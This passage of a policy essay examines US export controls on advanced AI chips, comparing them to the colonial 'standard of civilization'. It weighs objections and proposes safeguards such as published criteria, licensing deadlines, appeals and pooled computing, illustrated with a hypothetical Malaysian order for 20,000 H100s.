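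Indian critics have used similar language. MP-IDSA writes of "new hierarchies of access" and notes that the controls put Singapore, a trusted American partner, in the same class as Yemen. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India?* (2025) argues that the controls treated Tier 2 countries as followers, not partners. ORF America, a Washington think tank with Indian roots, warned that the United States would damage its reputation in the "Majority World", a term for the countries where most people live. ORF America and Harithas mainly warned Washington about its own interests, whereas Kumar objects that the tiers violate the equality of states.

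The phrase "digital colonialism" is older than the chip controls. In 2019 Michael Kwet used it to describe American companies' power over software, hardware and networks in the Global South, and Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias used "data colonialism" to describe the way companies appropriate information about people's lives. Their complaints concern technology that reaches poorer countries on bad terms, while the tiers would have kept some of it out. Manuel Castells came closer to describing that problem in 1998, when he wrote of Africa's "technological apartheid", meaning its exclusion from the information economy, but he was not describing a legal ranking of states.

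### Objections and replies

#### Chips are goods, not legal status

Poland kept its courts, its treaties and its seat at the United Nations while in Tier 2. This is enough for the comparison to fail under Tzouvala's legal definition of the standard.

Some conditions on access can also interfere with a government's decisions, as the threat of import restrictions in the November 2026 rule does. Other conditions do not interfere in this way. A long wait for a licence, for example, may damage a Brazilian company's business without taking any authority from a Brazilian court.

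#### Security risk is not culture

American officials can worry that chips will reach the Chinese military without looking down on Malaysia, and the smuggling is real.

However, whether a country is treated differently when the risk changes is a better test than whether the risk is real. Western governments had genuine fears about Japanese courts in 1858, but the merchants in the treaty ports kept finding reasons for delay after Japan had reformed its law.

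The American controls partly fail that test, because under both the diffusion rule and the November 2026 rule a company's home country could matter more than how well it guarded its chips. American officials may find it easier to punish American companies, but the rules still use nationality in place of evidence about the individual company.

None of this shows a belief that the people in the lower class are inferior. Lorimer stated that belief openly, but the American rules contain nothing like it. The objection therefore defeats the claim that the United States has revived the old doctrine. It is a weaker defense of particular placements, which may be unfair for other reasons.

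#### Buyers have other suppliers

A buyer with a tolerable alternative can refuse bad terms. In early 2025, buyers of advanced chips had no good alternative to Nvidia. Harithas judged Huawei to be one or two generations behind Nvidia and unable to replace it in the short term. The diffusion rule would also have discouraged companies from using Chinese equipment, since a company that depended on that equipment could not have become a validated end user.

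The Takshashila Institution expected the rule to push many countries closer to either the United States or China. Harithas considered a third possibility, in which a group of Tier 2 countries would build their own AI system and rely more on open models. Their system would be less advanced than the best American one, but it might be good enough for most public services.

The objection is stronger for models than for chips. Abhivardhan and Panda (2026), in *Chips, Code, and Control*, point out that governments can regulate chips at factories and ports, while code, data and skilled people are harder to contain. They think India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore can use this difference to become more independent. That is plausible for ordinary uses, since the best open-weight models are only some months behind the leading closed ones. It is less plausible for a country that wants to train a leading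 model, because training one still requires the chips.

#### Dependence without a doctrine of inferiority

Some critics may prefer to drop the comparison with the standard of civilization. A country can be subordinate because it relies on one supplier, whatever the supplier thinks of its people. Abhivardhan and Panda describe how a few actors control steps in chipmaking that nobody else can perform, so they can exclude whole nations from technological progress. They also warn that a foreign platform could cripple a country's digital economy without an embargo by changing its terms, degrading a model or cutting off access. Three days before their paper appeared, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models because of an American order.

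This argument is more convincing than the cultural one because it requires no hidden motive and the dependence is easy to demonstrate. But dependence alone is not subordination. The United States relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, yet few people would call it subordinate to the Netherlands. The Netherlands also needs American components and protection, so each side could hurt the other. Even with its niobium, Brazil has much less to withhold from the United States, so Washington can ask more of it. The UAE was in a better position because it had money to invest.

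The choice between these two accounts affects what a country should ask for. If the wrong were a doctrine of inferiority, the United States could largely correct it by renouncing the doctrine and removing the ranking. It removed the tiers in November 2026, yet afterwards Brazil needed a licence for almost any advanced chip. Brazil's complaint is better understood as about dependence, and it will last until Brazil has another supplier or some assurance about how the United States will use its power to refuse.

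## What would make conditional access easier to defend

A government can make its refusals to sell more predictable by binding itself to rules. Some limits on advanced chips may be justified, because a military rival could use the chips and smugglers do supply it. In return, Shivam Kumar asks in an essay for Völkerrechtsblog for at least a publicly stated basis for each classification, a real role for affected states in setting the criteria, and a procedure for review. An assessor would also ask who judges, how quickly, what the judging state owes the others, and what a distrusted country may still buy.

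### Criteria, reasons and the judge

BIS listed five countries in November 2026 for their risk of diversion, but it did not state how much diversion puts a country on the list or how little would take it off. Under a clearer criterion, inspectors could compare the chips shipped to a country with the chips they can find there, and the country would need no licence while fewer than, say, 1 per cent were missing. A fixed test would prevent the kind of open-ended demand Britain made of China in 1902.

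The count would also test the exemption for American-owned companies, which could favour American cloud firms in Thailand, according to The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026). Those firms would deserve the advantage only if they lost fewer chips than other firms. The drawback is weaker security, since smugglers who know the limit can try to stay below it. A count also misses chips that stay in place but serve a forbidden customer over the internet.

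Published reasons would let Brazil answer the suspicion against it. They might also expose an informant or an intercepted message, but that risk is probably smaller than it looks. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that on 24 November, eight days after releasing the rule, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. None of the seven was listed under Brazil. If officials can name companies publicly, they can often tell a country which companies put it on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security also has procedures for protecting national security information when a court reviews its decisions, so secrecy need not rule out review.

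A judge without a stake in the result is harder to find. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, and *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. An international panel would correct the conflict of interest, but many of its members would come from countries that want the chips, and the United States would have to show them its intelligence. It would be easier to have independent auditors count the chips and publish the result, and leave the decision to Washington. American officials would still have a stake in the outcome, but they would have to defend any decision that went against the count.

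### Deadlines and appeals

American law already sets deadlines for export licence decisions. According to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, BIS has nine days for a first review, and other departments then have 30 days to make a recommendation. Committees settle disagreements, and BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the President within 90 days.

CSIS surveyed exporters in early 2026 and received 31 usable responses. Of those who answered the question, 56 per cent reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and only 22 per cent reported averages within the legal limit. BIS had reported an average of 38 days for 2023. The comparison is rough, because firms with bad experiences were more likely to respond and the survey could not separate sales to allies from sales to China. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness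 with China*, found similar complaints in a July survey for an exporters' lobby, also of 31 firms. The surveys are decent evidence that BIS does not keep to the legal deadline, but weak evidence of how long a hospital in Malaysia would wait.

A deadline therefore needs a rule for what happens when officials miss it. Smugglers could benefit from flooding BIS with paperwork if overdue applications were automatically approved, while automatic refusal would let officials reject anyone by doing nothing. Sending overdue cases to a reviewer avoids both problems, though it takes up officials' time. CSIS recommends milder remedies, including more licensing officers, published data on processing times and automatic updates for applicants. The updates would help small firms most, since several large firms had hired lawyers with personal connections to BIS officials to find out where their applications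 stood.

Uncertainty can do damage before anyone applies. Three days before BIS released the rule, bankers reported that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of the year.

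The Commerce Department's licensing of private Earth-observation satellites offers a useful precedent for appeals. Under *15 C.F.R. § 960.18*, a company can appeal a refusal, a licence condition, a missed deadline or the tier officials assigned to its satellite system. It must show that the decision was arbitrary, unlawful or based on a clear factual error. The five countries on the chip list have no such appeal because BIS listed them by regulation. They may ask BIS to amend the regulation, but BIS has no duty to agree.

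A similar appeal for chips would let a listed country challenge its placement, but it would slow decisions. If it followed the satellite model exactly, it also would not be independent, because the Secretary of Commerce decides satellite appeals and can add countries to the chip list. The satellite tiers rank equipment, so they offer no precedent for an appeal by a foreign government.

### Duties on the United States and a minimum of access

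Malaysia took on new duties within days of the blacklisting. Mustaffa reports that its trade ministry arranged for data-centre operators to be told not to host or serve the seven entities. The United States accepted no matching duty, not even to give Malaysia the importers' names it had requested. Sharing those names would reduce exporters' commercial secrecy somewhat, but it would make the American rule easier to enforce.

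The United States could also promise not to withdraw an approval without cause. In 2023 it let the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix import American equipment into their Chinese factories without a licence for each shipment. It revoked that status in 2025 and later replaced it with annual licences. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that by August 2026 both companies were testing Chinese tools as a precaution. Approvals that held for a fixed term would prevent such withdrawals, but they would slow Washington's response to a new threat. Washington could still respond almost as quickly if it suspended an approval first and gave its reasons within a month.

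A minimum level of access would help countries such as Haiti, which face refusal for reasons unrelated to AI. The diffusion rule's allowance for small orders, about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, was a partial model. Harithas notes that it would have benefited buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, who had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip. But a fixed minimum would shrink in value, just as the country cap would have. Harithas estimates that an allowance of that size would cover perhaps 217 of the chips available in 2027, so the minimum would have to rise as chips improve. It would also let smugglers build up a large stock through many small buyers.

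### Proposals for shared rules

All these safeguards leave one government in charge. Some proposals would instead bind several governments, or share the computing power itself.

**International inspection.** Kumar cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as proof that states can put a technology with military uses under common oversight. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, drafted a treaty that relies on similar monitoring. The United States and China would lead it. Members would keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in monitored facilities and ban the largest training runs. American companies would face the same limits as everyone else, which would remove a major objection to the export controls.

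Kumar warns that the nuclear agency is itself hierarchical, since its inspections bind non-nuclear states more tightly than nuclear ones. Kumar also thinks powerful states have almost no will to accept binding oversight of their own technology. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI, which supports Kumar's view.

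**Verified data centres.** In May 2025 the US senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported advanced chips to include a way to verify their location. That August, Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued that backdoors and "kill switches" in chips would give hackers a way in. But a location check doesn't have to include a way to turn the chip off, and by December Nvidia had built optional software that can estimate where a chip is. The more serious weakness is that a chip's location does not show who is using it remotely.

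Malaysia may do some of the checking itself. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the government is considering a law that would let it monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips. The inspectors would remain under Malaysian authority, but their reports would help Malaysia's case only if Washington trusted them.

**Pooled computing.** At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a 3-billion-dollar fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. Harithas puts the price of 50,000 H100s at roughly 1.25 billion dollars, or 25,000 dollars each. The whole fund would therefore buy 120,000:

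3,000,000,000 ÷ 25,000 = 120,000

Spending the whole fund on chips would leave nothing for buildings, electricity or training, and it would buy well under half of what the diffusion rule would have let a single approved company hold in one country by 2027. That would still be a lot for universities that have almost no chips. But the fund would need an American licence to put them in Brazil or Malaysia, so it would do more to ease the shortage of chips than to reduce dependence on the United States.

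### Whether fair criteria would entrench the ranking

Kumar objects that published standards would be another system for sorting states, and that the technologically strongest states would have the most influence over what counts as principled. A ranking with inspectors and appeals is also easier to defend than a crude one, so it may last longer. Tzouvala's case against involving the Security Council rests on a similar worry.

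Criteria that look neutral can also favour countries that are already dominant. Harithas points out that the large cloud companies in Tier 1 already had much of the security and monitoring that the diffusion rule required. Many companies in Tier 2 had built their networks with cheaper Chinese equipment, which they would have had to replace at considerable cost.

The main reply is that Washington will rank countries anyway, and that an unpublished ranking is worse for them. A government cannot prepare to meet criteria it has not seen, or prove that officials applied them differently to a neighbour. Siam at least knew after 1920 that it had to finish its legal codes. Kumar ends with a similar but more modest claim, that shared governance that includes the affected states is better than none, even if it is not perfectly just.

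This reply is convincing if the choice is between publishing a ranking and keeping the same ranking unpublished, but it does not show that more countries should be ranked. Reformers could answer part of the objection by making each listing expire after a year unless officials produced new evidence. This would take staff time, and a missed deadline might leave a dangerous gap in restrictions.

### An application for 20,000 chips

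Suppose the Malaysian government orders 20,000 H100s for a public data centre that will serve local universities and hospitals. At the price above, the chips cost about 500 million dollars. An American exporter applies for the licence on 4 January 2027.

| Stage | Under present discretion | With the safeguards | Does it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | The exporter | The exporter, with Malaysia as a party | Yes |
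| First delivery | None before BIS decides | 1,700 chips at once | Yes |
| Test | BIS's judgement of the risk | A published limit of 1 per cent on missing chips, and any evidence against this buyer | Yes |
| Deadline | 4 April, with no penalty for delay | 4 April, after which a reviewer takes the case | Yes |
| After a refusal | The exporter may ask the head of BIS to reconsider | Malaysia may also contest the refusal and its listing before an independent reviewer | Yes |
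| Need for American permission | Yes | Yes | No |

At present, the decision could easily come late. Only seven CSIS respondents did not list China as a main market, but they reported a median review of 135 days, which would run to 19 May. If BIS intends to refuse, it must tell the exporter why, as far as secrecy allows, and give the exporter 20 days to respond. Malaysia's government has no formal part in this exchange but can use diplomacy. According to The Straits Times, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim raised the chip rule with Trump at a summit in Manila, though a smaller country might not get such a meeting.

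The safeguards would make the result depend much more on evidence. Suppose exporters' records show 100,000 advanced chips in Malaysia, so the limit is 1,000 missing chips. If the auditors cannot account for 800 of the chips, BIS has to approve the order unless it has evidence against this particular data centre. If they cannot account for 3,000, BIS can refuse, and Malaysia knows it has to trace more than 2,000 of them before it tries again. At present, BIS has the discretion to approve or refuse in either case.

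A refusal based on good evidence would stand under both systems, and the hospitals would go without most of the chips. A later American government could also repeal the safeguards unless a treaty protected them, and it might withdraw from the treaty. The safeguards would not give Malaysia another supplier either. Anwar told parliament on 1 December that the country had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.
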